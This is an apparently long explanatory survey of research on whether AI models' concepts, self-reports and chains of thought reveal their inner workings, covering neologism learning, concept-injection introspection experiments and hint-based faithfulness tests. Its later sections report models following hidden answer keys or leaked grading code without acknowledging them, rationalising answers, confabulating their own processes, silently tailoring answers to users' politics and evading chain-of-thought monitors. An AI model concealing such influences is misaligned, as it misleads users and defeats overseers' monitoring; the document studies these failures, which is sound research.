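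A useful new word is specific enough to be informative and general enough to be reused. "Thing" conveys very little because it applies to everything. A word for the exact arrangement of the chairs around one table would hardly ever be used again, and a complete record of a network's arithmetic is too specific in the same way. A new word also reminds people that a machine's concept may differ from the human one it resembles. When OpenAI researchers found a unit in a network that tracked whether a text was positive or negative, they called it a "sentiment neuron". The familiar word makes it easy to assume that the unit matches what people mean by sentiment.

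One objection is that existing words are enough, because a longer description can always replace a new word. Hewitt and colleagues largely accept this. They grant that ordinary language may be able to describe any concept, but point out that it would be awkward to describe a house every time one wanted to mention it, and that nobody could then form words like "houseboat". Their argument therefore supports a weaker claim than their title does. It shows that some concepts would be laborious to discuss in existing words, but not whether any are impossible to express.

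The evidence on how far machine concepts differ from human ones is mixed. DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself and never saw a human game, yet *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (2022) found that probes could read many human chess concepts from its activations. In *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025) studied another network that plays at grandmaster level. Concepts such as control of the centre were readable with up to 85% accuracy in its early layers, but only 50 to 65% in deeper ones. They interpret this as a drift towards "alien" representations. Accuracy may also fall because earlier layers have already used these concepts, so the deeper layers no longer need them in a readable form.

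### New words that a model can define

Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025), in *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, tested the proposal on Gemma-3-4B. They added a new word to the model's vocabulary and trained only the list of numbers that represents it. Each training example contained a question, the instruction "Give me a ___ answer" with the new word in the gap, and an answer of the desired kind, such as a very short or a flattering one. Across seven kinds of answer, the new word moved the model's behaviour an average of 92% of the way from its default to that of the training examples.

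The researchers then asked Gemma what each new word meant, though it had seen the words only in use and never with a definition. It described a word trained on deliberately wrong answers as "a lack of complete, coherent, or meaningful answers". To test such reports, the researchers replaced the new word in the prompt with its reported meaning and checked whether the answers changed in the same way. Definitions that another model compiled from Gemma's replies to 12 questions produced 83% of the full change, compared with 25% for the first synonym Gemma gave.

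Some synonyms worked for the models but would puzzle a person. For the word trained on single-sentence answers, one of Gemma's suggestions was "lack". Asking for "a lack answer" cut Gemma's average reply from 42.9 sentences to 15.8 and also shortened the replies of Gemini, a different model.

Five of the seven definitions produced at least 76% of the change. The one for long answers produced only 39%, but the new word itself had produced only 36%. The definition for answers that often contain the word "like" failed more clearly, producing 32% when the new word had produced the full change. Gemma had learned this behaviour but could not describe it accurately, even though plain English has the words for it ("use 'like' a lot").

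These seven kinds of answer have ordinary English descriptions, so they don't directly test the claim about alien concepts. Another experiment came closer by using a new word for answers that a stronger model, Gemini, rates as more probable than its usual ones. Gemma produced such answers 67% of the time when the prompt contained the new word, and 28% when it contained five examples instead. Someone could use the word to get these answers without knowing what they have in common.

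### Teaching a concept by example

People, too, can often do things they can't explain. The philosopher Michael Polanyi called this tacit knowledge and summed it up in 1966 as "we can know more than we can tell". A witness who can't describe a face may still pick it out of a row of photographs, and cyclists learn to balance mainly by practising.

Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, tested whether people could learn a machine's concepts without having them put into words. They defined a concept as a direction *v* in AlphaZero's activations. To find one, they compared the activations *z*⁺ along the line of play that AlphaZero chose with the activations *z*⁻ along a worse line. They looked for the simplest *v*, meaning one with few large entries, that satisfied

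v · z⁺ ≥ v · z⁻

at every step compared. In other words, the concept had to be at least as strongly present in the chosen line as in the worse one. They reversed the inequality for plans that avoid something.

Most of the directions they found were useless for teaching. The researchers kept a concept only if an earlier, weaker version of AlphaZero could learn it from example positions and apply it to new ones. They also required that AlphaZero's own games represent the concept better than human games did. In one remaining example, most players would keep attacking the black king by capturing with a rook, but AlphaZero moves its queen back to regroup on the other side of the board. The researchers describe the concept as roughly "dynamic piece maneuvers that span the chess board", but warn that such concepts are difficult to label without oversimplifying them.

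Four grandmasters took part, all current or former world champions. Each solved puzzles based on three or four concepts, studied AlphaZero's solutions to those puzzles, and then solved new puzzles based on the same concepts. They received no labels or verbal explanations. A solution counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's.

| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
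| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Together, the four grandmasters went from 13 correct answers out of 52 to 24 out of 51. They improved on 8 of the 13 concepts, stayed level on 3 and got worse on 2. Only four players took part, and Schut and colleagues describe the result as a proof of concept. The puzzles also varied in difficulty, and the grandmasters may have learned to look for stranger moves in general. The human study had no second group that studied random AlphaZero positions, which could have tested this. The experiment gives moderate evidence that people can learn a concept that nobody has named, and weaker evidence that they learned exactly the concept in AlphaZero's activations.

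The grandmasters could in principle have learned the same concepts through a chat, because any chess position or sequence of moves can be written as text. Most players would still find a diagram easier to follow, although it contains the same information. Examples, a new term defined by those examples, or a picture can therefore convey ideas that are hard to put into a sentence. But a user would first have to know what to ask for, and in this case the researchers had to find the concepts in AlphaZero's activations before anyone could teach them.

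## Can a model observe and report its own processes?

People often give wrong reasons for their behaviour. In 1977 the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described an experiment in which shoppers inspected four pairs of nylon stockings laid out in a row and chose the best pair. The pairs were identical, but shoppers chose the one on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. Nobody mentioned position when the researchers asked them to explain their choice, and almost everyone denied that it could have influenced them when asked directly.

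In another experiment that Nisbett and Wilson discuss, students read a job applicant's file and judged her. The researchers varied details of the file, such as whether she had spilled coffee, to measure how much each one changed the judgements. The students' estimates of these effects were mostly wrong, but they closely matched the estimates of people who had not read the file and could only guess. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people often infer the causes of their judgements from common beliefs about such causes, rather than observing them, and are right when those beliefs are right. The title of their paper, *Telling More Than We Can Know*, reverses Polanyi's remark that we can know more than we can tell.

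*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Anthropic, 2025) describes a similar case in Claude 3.5 Haiku. Researchers traced how the model adds 36 and 59. One route through the network estimates the size of the sum, while a parallel route works out that numbers ending in 6 and 9 have a sum ending in 5. Together they give 95. But when the researchers asked the model how it had reached the answer, it said it had added 6 and 9 to get 15, carried the one, then added the tens, as schools teach. This is a confabulation, a sincere-sounding but false account of one's own process. The model probably learned this explanation from its training text, which must contain many descriptions of the school method and none of what Claude 3.5 Haiku does internally.

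### What counts as introspection

One false report doesn't show that every report is false. To find out whether a model can ever report on itself properly, Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, sets four criteria for a report about an internal state:

1. **Accuracy.** The report must be correct. The story about carrying the one fails here.
2. **Grounding.** The state must cause the report, so that a different state would have led to a different report. A model may correctly call itself a neural network only because it learned that sentence in training.
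3. **Internality.** The influence must run inside the network and not through text the model has already written. A model that keeps mentioning the sea, and then concludes that it is preoccupied with the sea, has learned this in the same way as any reader.
4. **Metacognitive representation.** The network must represent the fact that it is in this state before it reports it. Suppose researchers stimulate a model's representation of love and ask what it is thinking about. "I am thinking about love" may only mean that "love" had become the most probable next word.

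Under a simple definition, introspection is a report about an internal state that is accurate and that the state itself caused. These two criteria are called accuracy and grounding. A stricter definition adds internality and metacognitive representation, which exclude two easy ways of meeting the simple one. Lindsey, a researcher at Anthropic, offers only indirect evidence for metacognitive representation.

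### Concept injection

A researcher can check a report about an internal state only if the researcher knows what the state is. Lindsey's solution is to create the state by steering. The method, called concept injection, works like this:

1. Ask the model to talk about a word, such as "bread", and record the activation just before it replies. Subtract the average activation for many other words. The result is a direction for bread.
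2. In a new conversation, tell the model that a researcher can inject "thoughts" into its network and will do so in some trials.
3. Add the bread direction to the activations at one layer, starting just before the question and continuing through the reply. In control trials, add nothing.
4. Ask the model whether it detects an injected thought and, if so, what the thought is about.
5. Count the trial as a success only if the reply is coherent, claims to detect a thought and names the right concept. The claim must also come before the first mention of the concept, so that the model can't have noticed the injection by reading its own reply.

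Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded in about 20% of trials at the layer and strength that worked best. It made no false claims in 100 control trials. Claude Opus 4 did about as well, and the other Claude models Lindsey tested did worse. Opus 4 and 4.1 were also the most capable models in the experiment, but among the rest, more capable models weren't consistently better at the task.

In one failed trial with the direction for "ocean", the model denied detecting anything but added that the ocean remained calm, so the injection affected the reply without leading to a report. In another, the model denied an injection, wrote "amphitheaters" in the middle of an unrelated sentence, remarked that this was odd and then correctly named the concept. That reply fails the internality test because the model could have inferred the concept from its own strange sentence.

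Lindsey also tested whether injections make a model more likely to answer yes to any question. They did not increase the number of yeses to unrelated questions whose correct answer was no. Random directions had some effect, but they needed greater strength and led the model to claim a detection in only 9 of 100 trials. The wording of the question mattered a lot. When Lindsey asked Opus 4.1 only whether it was experiencing anything unusual, injections raised the rate of yeses from 20% to 42%, but just 2 of 50 replies suggested that the model had noticed the concept.

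Another of Lindsey's experiments is closer to how a model might use introspection. The researchers inserted the word "bread" into the model's side of a conversation, where it made no sense, and then asked the model whether it had meant to write that. Opus 4.1 called it an accident. When they also added the bread direction to the activations before the word, the model said it had meant to write the word and explained why. The text was the same in both cases, so the difference must have come from the activations. The experiment also shows that researchers can make a model claim an intention it never had.

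Outside researchers can't inject anything into Claude, but they have repeated the experiment on open models. Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, used 821 concepts and two of the largest open models. Macar, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, used 500 concepts and a smaller model, Gemma-3-27B. The settings differ, so these figures are not a ranking:

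| Model | Claims a detection after an injection | Claims a detection without one | Claims a detection and names the concept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B, best layer for each measure | 54% | 0% | 14% |
| Llama 3.1 405B, best layer | 32% | 0% | 13% |
| Gemma-3-27B, weak injection | 11% | 0% | 5% |
| The same, with refusals suppressed | 64% | 7% | 24% |

The last row shows a test of whether chat models have learned to deny having internal states. Developers train them to refuse certain requests, and this training creates a direction in the activations that promotes refusal. When Macar and colleagues removed that direction, Gemma detected almost six times as many injections but also began to make some false claims. They then trained one extra direction to help the model report. On concepts it had not seen in this training, the detection rate rose by 75 percentage points and false claims stayed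 at zero.

A prompt can have a similar effect. In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) gave a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model a document arguing that AI introspection is possible. The model's sensitivity to injections rose from 0.3% to 39.9%, while false claims rose by only 0.6 percentage points. Without the document, the model's middle layers showed clear signs of detection, but the last layers weakened them before the model answered no. So part of what looks like an inability to introspect is a learned habit of denial, which fits the "will not" in Viégas and Wattenberg's phrase at least as much as the "cannot".

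### Detecting a change without identifying it

The table shows that the open models noticed injections far more often than they could name the concept. Lederman and Mahowald found that 75% of Qwen's 4,733 wrong guesses were "apple", which was also Llama's most common wrong guess, at 21%. The wrong guesses were mostly common, concrete and pleasant words, and they had no clear connection to the injected concept. If the models had partly perceived the concept, one would expect near misses, such as "river" for "ocean".

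Three further experiments support the same conclusion. In the first, the researchers made the model acknowledge the instructions with the concept word, such as "Bread.", instead of its usual "Ok." At one layer, this raised Qwen's rate of correct naming from 6% to 24%, while its detection rate rose by at most 11 percentage points at any layer. In the second, they stopped the injection before the reply began. Qwen detected about as many injections as before, but it mentioned the right concept much less often when the injection was at a later layer. In the third, they measured how far into the reply the guesses came. Wrong guesses came about 12 words in, and right ones came later, after as many as 43 words on average.

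Lederman and Mahowald conclude that the models detect that something is unusual but not what it is. The continuing injection then makes the concept word more and more probable, until the model sometimes writes it. This would mean that in many of the successes in the table, the model really detected something unusual but did not get the concept's name from that detection. Lederman and Mahowald compare this to Nisbett and Wilson's view that people may notice that something happened in their minds and then make up the details.

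Even the detection result should be read with caution. At many layers, an injected Qwen was as likely to say yes when asked if *another* model had received an injection as when asked about itself. At the layers where this didn't happen, it still claimed to feel as though it had hands in up to 29% of coherent replies at one setting, and agreed in 16% that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. It claimed to detect an injected thought more often than it made either of these claims, so Lederman and Mahowald think part of the effect is real. But a user who heard only the claim about hands could not tell that it was baseless.

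Macar and colleagues traced how the detection works inside Gemma. A group of components they call gates makes the model answer no by default. An injection activates many other components in earlier layers, each sensitive to changes in a particular direction, and these suppress the gates so that the model can answer yes. Other components, mainly in later layers, name the concept. The base model, which has learned to predict text but hasn't been trained as a chatbot, doesn't have a working version of this mechanism. It claimed to detect an injection in about 40% of trials with an injection and 42% of trials without one. In the OLMo models, whose developers publish versions from each stage of training, the ability first appeared when the developers trained the model to prefer better answers over worse ones.

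### Does a model know itself better than an observer does?

You usually know that you are hungry without watching your own behaviour, while other people have to infer it from your face or your words. Philosophers call this way of knowing your own states privileged access. An outside observer lacks it, even one who sees the same inputs and outputs. The students who judged the job applicant seem not to have had it, since other people's guesses were as good as the students' own reports. If a chatbot also lacks privileged access, a user who asks it about itself learns nothing that a good observer couldn't have worked out.

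In *Looking Inward* (2024), Felix Binder and colleagues trained a model to predict its own behaviour, such as whether its answer to a given prompt would favour a short-term or a long-term option. They trained a second model to make the same predictions, using records of the first model's behaviour. The first model predicted itself better than the second did, which suggests that it used information the records did not contain. The researchers could not get the same result on more complex tasks.

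Siyuan Song, Jennifer Hu and Kyle Mahowald found no evidence that models have special access to their own knowledge of grammar in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (2025). A model's probabilities measure this knowledge directly, since it should assign a higher probability to "the keys are here" than to "the keys is here". The researchers also asked models which sentences were grammatical, then compared each model's answers with its own probabilities and with those of a very similar model. The answers matched the model's own probabilities no better than the other model's, so they could have come from general knowledge of English.

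*In-Context Neurofeedback* (Aoki, Takatsuki and colleagues, 2026) recounts a dispute about temperature, a setting that makes a model's choice of tokens more or less random. The dispute shows how easy it is to mistake inference for privileged access. Iulia Comsa and Murray Shanahan had reported that a model could identify its own temperature after writing a sentence. Song and others then asked models for a "crazy" or a "factual" sentence. The models generally reported a high temperature after the crazy sentence and a low one after the factual sentence, whatever the real setting. Another model that read the same prompt and sentence judged the temperature just as well.

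Dillon Plunkett and colleagues designed a 2025 experiment in which neither common sense nor the conversation could give the answer away. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, who are critics of this field, call it the most carefully controlled positive result. The experimenters trained GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini to choose between products, such as flats or refrigerators, on behalf of 100 fictional people. Each person had five random weights *p* between −100 and 100, one for each attribute of the product. The right choice was the option with the higher value of

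U(x) = Σ pᵢ · (xᵢ − minᵢ) / (maxᵢ − minᵢ)

Here xᵢ is the product's value on attribute *i*, such as its price or noise level, and the fraction scales every attribute to between 0 and 1. The training examples showed only the choices, not the weights.

In separate conversations, Plunkett and colleagues asked the models how heavily they weighted each attribute. The answers correlated with the weights behind their actual choices at 0.54 for GPT-4o and 0.50 for GPT-4o-mini, where 1 is a perfect match. Models without the training that instilled these preferences could not guess the weights, with correlations of 0.10 and −0.01. The researchers then trained the models on examples of accurate reports, which raised the correlations to 0.74 and 0.75 for people and products not in those examples. Reports about preferences the researchers had not instilled also improved, from 0.46 to 0.71 and from 0.40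 to 0.70. Developers can therefore train models to report on themselves more accurately. Another method trains a separate model to describe the activations of the model under study, which itself reports nothing.

The models may still have produced these reports without observing their own processes. Plunkett and colleagues point out that training may have stored facts about the preferences, which the models then recalled when asked. A person who knows that she always picks the quiet hotel can say so without observing how she decides. The reports also describe stable preferences, not the computation behind any one choice.

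### The case against introspection

Singh and colleagues argue that the evidence doesn't establish introspection in a strong sense, which they say requires both privileged access and second-order computation. Second-order computation means that the report comes from a representation about another representation, such as "my normal state has changed" or "I guessed that answer". Their experiments test two kinds of evidence, and one kind fails to show even privileged access.

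In a 2025 experiment, Li Ji-An and colleagues recorded a model's activations for sentences such as "I told my baby I loved her when she cried". They gave each sentence one of two labels, depending on where its activation fell along a chosen direction. They then showed the model labeled examples and asked it to label new sentences. The model often succeeded, but it may not have done so by observing its own activations. The labels partly matched the meaning of the sentences, such as whether they described something morally wrong, so the model could have learned to predict the labels from the text alone.

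Singh and colleagues tested this by scrambling the labels before they computed the direction. The labels still depended on the model's activations but no longer followed the meaning. The model's accuracy fell almost to what it would have scored by always giving the more common label. In a version that used the main directions along which the activations varied, a simple classifier predicted the labels at least as well as the model did, even though it was given only the lists of numbers that stand for the words before any layer has processed them.

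They found the same problem in a 2026 study by Noam Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues, in which a model read a false statement, such as that Rome is the capital of France, and had to predict how strongly its activations supported the true or the false answer. A classifier given only two names, such as France and Rome, and no indication of a conflict did as well as the models or better. With Gemma-3-27B, the classifier was right 57% of the time about the true answer and 50% about the false one, compared with 48% and 42% for Gemma. Garg raises the same objection against probe scores.

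This objection doesn't apply to concept injection, because the text doesn't show whether the researchers changed the activations. Singh and colleagues object instead that in Lindsey's design, "someone has changed my activations" and "something about this is unusual" are true in exactly the same trials. A model that only detects unusual situations would therefore get the same score as one that detects interference with its activations.

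To separate the two, the researchers added "gaslight" trials, in which they left the activations alone but used the prompt to tell the model that it was obsessed with a concept and that everything it wanted to say related to that concept. Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen3-32B, which had both reproduced Lindsey's results with few false claims and many correct detections, also reported injected thoughts in these trials. The models might have had no better answer to choose, so the researchers added the option of reporting a manipulated prompt. Llama then scored near chance and mostly chose the injection answer, while Qwen mostly reported no intervention.

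This is strong evidence against the claim that these models recognise interference with their activations as interference, but it doesn't rule out that they detect something about their own state. A person can feel their heart racing without knowing whether the cause is coffee or fear. Singh and colleagues accept that a system could similarly monitor its states without knowing where they came from. They also could not test the Claude models that produced Lindsey's original results.

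They argue more fundamentally that even a perfect score would not prove second-order computation. Suppose a program prints "my activations were altered" whenever an activation exceeds a certain size. Its reports could always be right and be caused by its internal state, yet the program would have no representation of itself. Every layer of a network uses the results of earlier layers, but nobody thinks that a model introspects when it judges whether a film review is positive. The same argument applies to Binder's result, because the model could have worked out its answer internally and based the prediction on that. This would be a form of privileged access, since an outsider couldn't do it, but it would involve no representation of the model's own thinking.

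Singh and colleagues suggest that better evidence would be a feature that represents "my processing is abnormal" and responds to many kinds of abnormality, not just one. The network should also use this feature as information about its own processing, for example to hedge an answer it reached under abnormal conditions. A printed sentence that nothing else in the network depends on would not be enough.

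The same problem affects claims that models can control their internal states. Lindsey found that a model told to think about aquariums while copying an unrelated sentence represented aquariums more strongly than one told not to. But the instruction mentions aquariums, so its wording may explain much of the effect. Aoki and colleagues removed that clue. Four models had to write the same sentence for 50 turns. After each turn they received a score computed from their activations, but they weren't told what it measured. Because the words were fixed, the models could raise the score only by changing their activations. They showed no reliable control. A few effects were statistically significant, but small and inconsistent across models and datasets.

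### Replies from inside the networks

Zou, Sun and colleagues answered some of these criticisms in *A Mechanistic Study of Language Model Introspection* (September 2026). They showed three models a list of ten words and injected a concept at one of the words, or at none. The model had to give the number of the altered word or answer "none". The researchers looked only at the first token of the reply, so the model could not infer the answer from its own text, and a bias towards yes would not help it pick the right word. On average, the models found the right word in 44 to 66% of trials, compared with 10% for random guessing among the words.

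The researchers then looked for the attention heads responsible, which are the parts of a network that carry information from one token to another. A group of 32 heads in the middle layers mainly affected whether the model reported a change, and one or two heads in a later layer affected which word it named. To test this, they copied the middle group's outputs from a trial with an injection at one word and the later heads' outputs from a trial with an injection at another. The models named the later heads' word in about 40% of cases and the middle group's word in 3 to 5%. When they reset the middle group to its normal state, the models mostly answered "none", even if the later heads still carried the location.

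These results answer the objection about text. When the researchers replaced a word in the list with an unexpected one and left the activations alone, the models rarely picked it out. This test is milder than the gaslight trials, though, because an unexpected word doesn't stand out much in a list of ten assorted words. The results also meet the grounding requirement, since the researchers could change the models' reports by changing specific parts of the network.

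These findings don't settle the question of second-order computation. Zou and colleagues argue that the model doesn't translate the injection directly into an answer, because another group of heads controls whether the injection is reported. But a burglar alarm also has one part that controls whether it rings and another that shows which window is open, and it has no representation of itself. Zou and colleagues reply that detecting an anomaly can be the first stage of introspection, provided the report meets Lindsey's criteria. The disagreement is now partly about what "introspection" should mean.

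The researchers also claim that their models respond to what was injected, not just to the fact that something changed. Random directions of the same size rarely led to a correct answer (0.8%, 6.7% and 0% for the three models). This comparison is less fair than it looks, because the researchers searched each model's English vocabulary for the 300 concepts that worked best but did not select the random directions. Reliability was also uneven. When they shuffled the number labels, Llama-3.1-8B correctly answered "none" in only 13% of the trials without an injection.

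Two months later, Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026), in *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, reported a result that doesn't fit this claim. They injected directions into one of nine sentences and asked a 32-billion-parameter OLMo base model which sentence they had altered. It was right 89.6% of the time. Half of the directions were random, so even if the model located every injected concept, it must also have located at least 79% of the random directions. Unlike the earlier task, this one had no "none" option and altered a whole sentence, which may explain part of the disagreement.

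Rubin and colleagues also give a reason not to read too much into such high scores. They trained a probe to find the altered sentence from the activation at the end of the prompt. In an untrained network with random weights, the probe was right 37% of the time, compared with 11% for guessing. Early in training, it reached 98% while the model's own answers were still at chance. An injection leaves a trace that spreads through the network and is easy to read. A model that learns to report this trace hasn't necessarily gained access to anything less obvious, such as why it recommended a film. The score also fell from 89.6% to 37.7% when the researchers moved the injection from the first layer to the seventh.

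*Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau, October 2026) addresses a different doubt, about whether trained reports of preferences have anything to do with how the model decides. The researchers repeated Plunkett's experiment with open Qwen3 models, training them only on choices. After 1,000 steps, a 32-billion-parameter model's choices correlated with the intended weights at 0.82, but its reports correlated with its choices at just 0.25. After 3,000 steps, the figures were 0.92 and 0.83. The model had learned to describe its preferences without being trained to do so, long after it had learned to act on them.

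The researchers also found a likely explanation. In the later version of the model, the preferences affected its choices starting at earlier layers. They suggest that a preference has to be stored early enough for the layers that produce reports to use it. Results from a 14-billion-parameter model supported this. It could not report its preferences accurately after normal training, but its reports were markedly better when the researchers trained only the first 10, 15 or 20 of its 40 layers.

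They then built 32 pairs of models that made similar choices, with one accurate and one inaccurate reporter in each pair. For every model, they measured which of the newly trained weights mattered for choosing and which for reporting. A similarity of 1 between the two measurements would mean that both tasks relied on the same weights in the same proportions. The average was 0.34 for the accurate reporters and 0.08 for the inaccurate ones. They also switched on only the weights that mattered most for one task and tested the model on the other. The accurate reporters needed 8 to 12 times fewer components than the inaccurate ones to recover the same share of the behaviour.

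This weakens the suspicion that a model chooses in one way and recites a separately stored description of itself. In models that report accurately, the choice and the report partly depend on the same stored information. This is evidence that the reports are grounded, but it doesn't show that the model observes itself deciding. The model could have stored the fact that Gregor Samsa dislikes noisy washing machines and used it both to choose for him and to describe his preferences. The measurements also overlap too much to show whether any single model's report is grounded, and a low similarity is only weak evidence that it isn't.

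Models can thus report some facts about their internal states, and training makes them better at it, but the reports are unreliable and researchers have verified them mostly for states that the researchers themselves created. Whether this amounts to observation remains in dispute. Even if the dispute were settled, a user may not be able to tell whether a particular answer came from introspection. If Viégas had asked ChatGPT whether it took her for a man, it could have answered correctly by rereading its own Portuguese, because the wording revealed its guess. In English the wording would not have revealed it, so a correct answer would have had to come from the model's internal state or from luck.

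## Does written reasoning show what produced the answer?

A chain of thought is ordinary sampled text, so researchers have to test whether it includes what influenced the answer. It seems more trustworthy than an explanation the user asks for afterward, because the model writes it first and then draws on it to produce the answer. *CoT Is Not Explainability* (2025) estimates that 244 of 1,000 recent papers using chains of thought also present them as a way to interpret the model. Among the papers on medical AI, 16 of 42 did so.

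### The hint test

The most common test has four steps:

1. Ask a model a multiple-choice question and record its answer.
2. Ask the question again with a hint that points to a different option, such as "A Stanford professor indicates the answer is (A)".
3. Keep only the cases in which the model switches to the hinted option.
4. Count how many chains of thought in these cases acknowledge the hint.

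The two prompts differ only in the hint, so a change in the model's answer is good evidence that the hint caused it. Models sometimes change their answers by chance, and careful studies correct for this.

Miles Turpin and colleagues introduced this kind of test in 2023. According to *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026), they planted biases in prompts, for example by attributing an answer to an authority or by always putting the right answers to the example questions in the same position. The models' answers shifted with the bias, but their chains of thought did not mention it.

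*Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Yanda Chen and colleagues, 2025) extended the test to models trained to reason at length. It used six kinds of hint, including the user's own guess, an answer key hidden in the question's metadata and a leaked piece of grading code. Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint in 25% of the cases where it had followed one, and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%. The chains of thought that left out the hint were longer than those that mentioned it, so brevity doesn't explain the omissions.

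Chen and colleagues also studied reinforcement learning, a form of training that makes high-scoring outputs more likely. Rewarding correct answers made the models acknowledge hints somewhat more often, but the improvement soon levelled off. Models that learned to exploit hints for reward mentioned the hints less than 2% of the time.

### Results for newer models

Later studies found that the rate of acknowledgement varied widely between models. Young tested 12 open models on 498 questions with the same six kinds of hint, and the rate ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. A model's family and training method predicted its rate better than its size did.

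Young also searched for keywords that showed awareness of the hint and found them in about 87.5% of the chains of thought but only 28.6% of the final answers. He suggests that the models systematically suppress the acknowledgement. A keyword count can't show whether the models suppress it or leave it out because answers are usually brief, but in both cases a user who reads only the answer misses the hint's influence.

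*Hint-based CoT faithfulness evals still mostly work*, a post on work at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, covers thirty models, including Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6. Anthropic had written in its system cards, the reports it publishes with new models, that the test no longer worked because recent Claude models hardly used hints. In the new experiments, every Claude model still followed some hints. Among OpenAI's models, GPT-5 acknowledged hints fairly often, but the newest GPT-5.6 models rarely acknowledged the ones they followed.

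All thirty models acknowledged wrong hints more often than correct ones, with a median gap of 34 percentage points. The researchers gave correct hints only on questions that a model had first answered wrong, and models sometimes get such questions right on a second attempt without needing the hint. Dropping those questions reduced the gap to 19 points. A model that follows a correct hint can also find a sound argument for the answer, so its chain of thought may look like any other solution.

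*CoTs remain monitorable when being unfaithful requires computation* (Dhoot, Hao and Roe, October 2026) reports results for eleven models. The researchers gave each model 60 difficult science questions that it could usually answer correctly, with a wrong answer planted in the metadata as a hint. They measured how often the model followed the hint without acknowledging it, and subtracted how often it chose the same option without a hint. The difference was 3 percentage points for gpt-oss-120b and 38 for GPT-5.5. The models that followed hints most often were not the ones that concealed them most. Gemini 3 Flash followed the most hints but acknowledged them at an average rate.

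The figures for the newest commercial models are less certain because their developers release only summaries of the reasoning, and a summary may omit a hint that the full reasoning mentioned.

### Preferences that the model finds for itself

The hint test usually puts the hint in the user's message. A chatbot that can search a user's email or browsing history may also be influenced by information the user never meant to give it. *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies…* (Gema, Rajani and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 15 open models. One scenario concerns a county board's vote on resettling Afghan refugees. The researchers indicated the user's political leaning either in a short profile or through raw material such as emails, and placed this information either in the user's message or in a tool call's result.

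They required the chain of thought to state a decision to tailor the answer to the user's preference, not just mention the preference. If a chain of thought notes that the user is conservative and then argues for the conservative side as though on the merits, it includes the fact but obscures how that fact shaped the answer.

All 15 models stated this decision less often when the preference came through a tool than when it was in the message, with a gap of 8 to 77 percentage points. They also stated it less often when they had to infer the preference from raw material. The 11 models the researchers checked usually identified the preference correctly when asked, so poor reading did not explain this. When the researchers told the models to name the source of every relevant piece of information and say how it had shaped the answer, the gap between message and tool shrank in seven models but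 grew in four. In some of the seven, it shrank mainly because the models became less open about preferences in the message.

Gema and colleagues also had another model, GPT-5.6 Luna, look for tailored answers. Given a random tailored answer and a random untailored one, Luna rated the tailored one as more suspicious in 71 to 73% of cases. Access to the chain of thought added 1 to 2 percentage points when the preference was in the message, but did not measurably help when the preference came from a tool, where the user is least likely to know about its influence. The weaker GPT-4o-mini gained 2 to 3 points either way.

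### Rationalised answers and steps without effect

A chain of thought can mislead by leaving out an influence. It can also be a rationalisation, an argument written to fit an answer the model has already reached. *Two Regimes of Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness* (Angdembay, Aryal and Rahimi, 2026) gives an example from Llama-3.1-8B. The model answered a maths problem with option E. After receiving a hint towards B, it wrote a derivation of B with no visible flaw and never mentioned the hint. A reader who saw only the second attempt would have taken it for a normal solution.

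A third failure is that some of the written steps have no effect on the answer. Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, looked for the point at which a model settles on an answer. They cut off a chain of thought after each sentence, made the model answer immediately and recorded its confidence *p*. The change made by sentence *i* is

Δᵢ = pᵢ − pᵢ₋₁

They call the sentence with the largest increase the commitment boundary. In gpt-oss-20b, this increase was typically 4.6 times as large as the next largest, so the model usually settled on its answer in one jump. The boundary came after 43 to 68% of the text in gpt-oss-20b, depending on the task, and after only 13 to 23% in Gemma-4-26B. The researchers had excluded problems that the models could solve without a chain of thought, so such problems can't explain the early boundaries.

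After the boundary, the models often went on to express doubts and recheck their work. To see how much this text mattered, the researchers changed numbers in gpt-oss-20b's solutions to competition maths problems. When they changed 20% of the numbers before the boundary, the answer stayed the same in 61% of runs, compared with 95% when they changed 20% of the numbers after it. When they changed half of the numbers, the figures were 27% and 72%.

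Scalena and colleagues call the later steps "epiphenomenal", meaning that they accompany the answer without affecting it. That is too strong as a general description, since changing half of the later numbers altered more than a quarter of the answers. The researchers also identify the settled part by comparing each forced answer with the model's final one, so any recheck that changed the answer would come before that part. A check that leaves the answer unchanged can still be worth doing, as when a person checks a sum and finds no mistake. The result does show that a reader can't tell from doubtful wording whether the answer is still open.

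### The argument from necessity

In *When Chain of Thought Is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors* (2025), Scott Emmons and colleagues defend the chain of thought by distinguishing two roles for it. If a model can work out the answer without writing, its chain of thought may be a rationalisation, and the real reason need not appear. If the task is too hard to do without writing, the model has to write down intermediate results, which an observer can read.

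They tested this by making the hint difficult to decode. The hint might give the rule (X + D) mod 4, with the letters numbered from A = 0, instead of naming an option. X is 23 and D is 3, which add up to 26. Dividing by 4 leaves a remainder of 2, so the hint points to option C. The Gemini models in the test rarely followed such hints, and when they did, they often wrote out the calculation.

Dhoot and colleagues found the same pattern in most of their eleven models. GPT-5.5's rate of concealed hint-following fell from 38 percentage points above chance with simple hints to 5 with complex ones. Claude Opus 4.8 still followed many complex hints but almost always showed its work. The experiment doesn't establish whether models ignored complex hints because they couldn't decode them silently or because having to spell out the calculation made them less likely to cheat.

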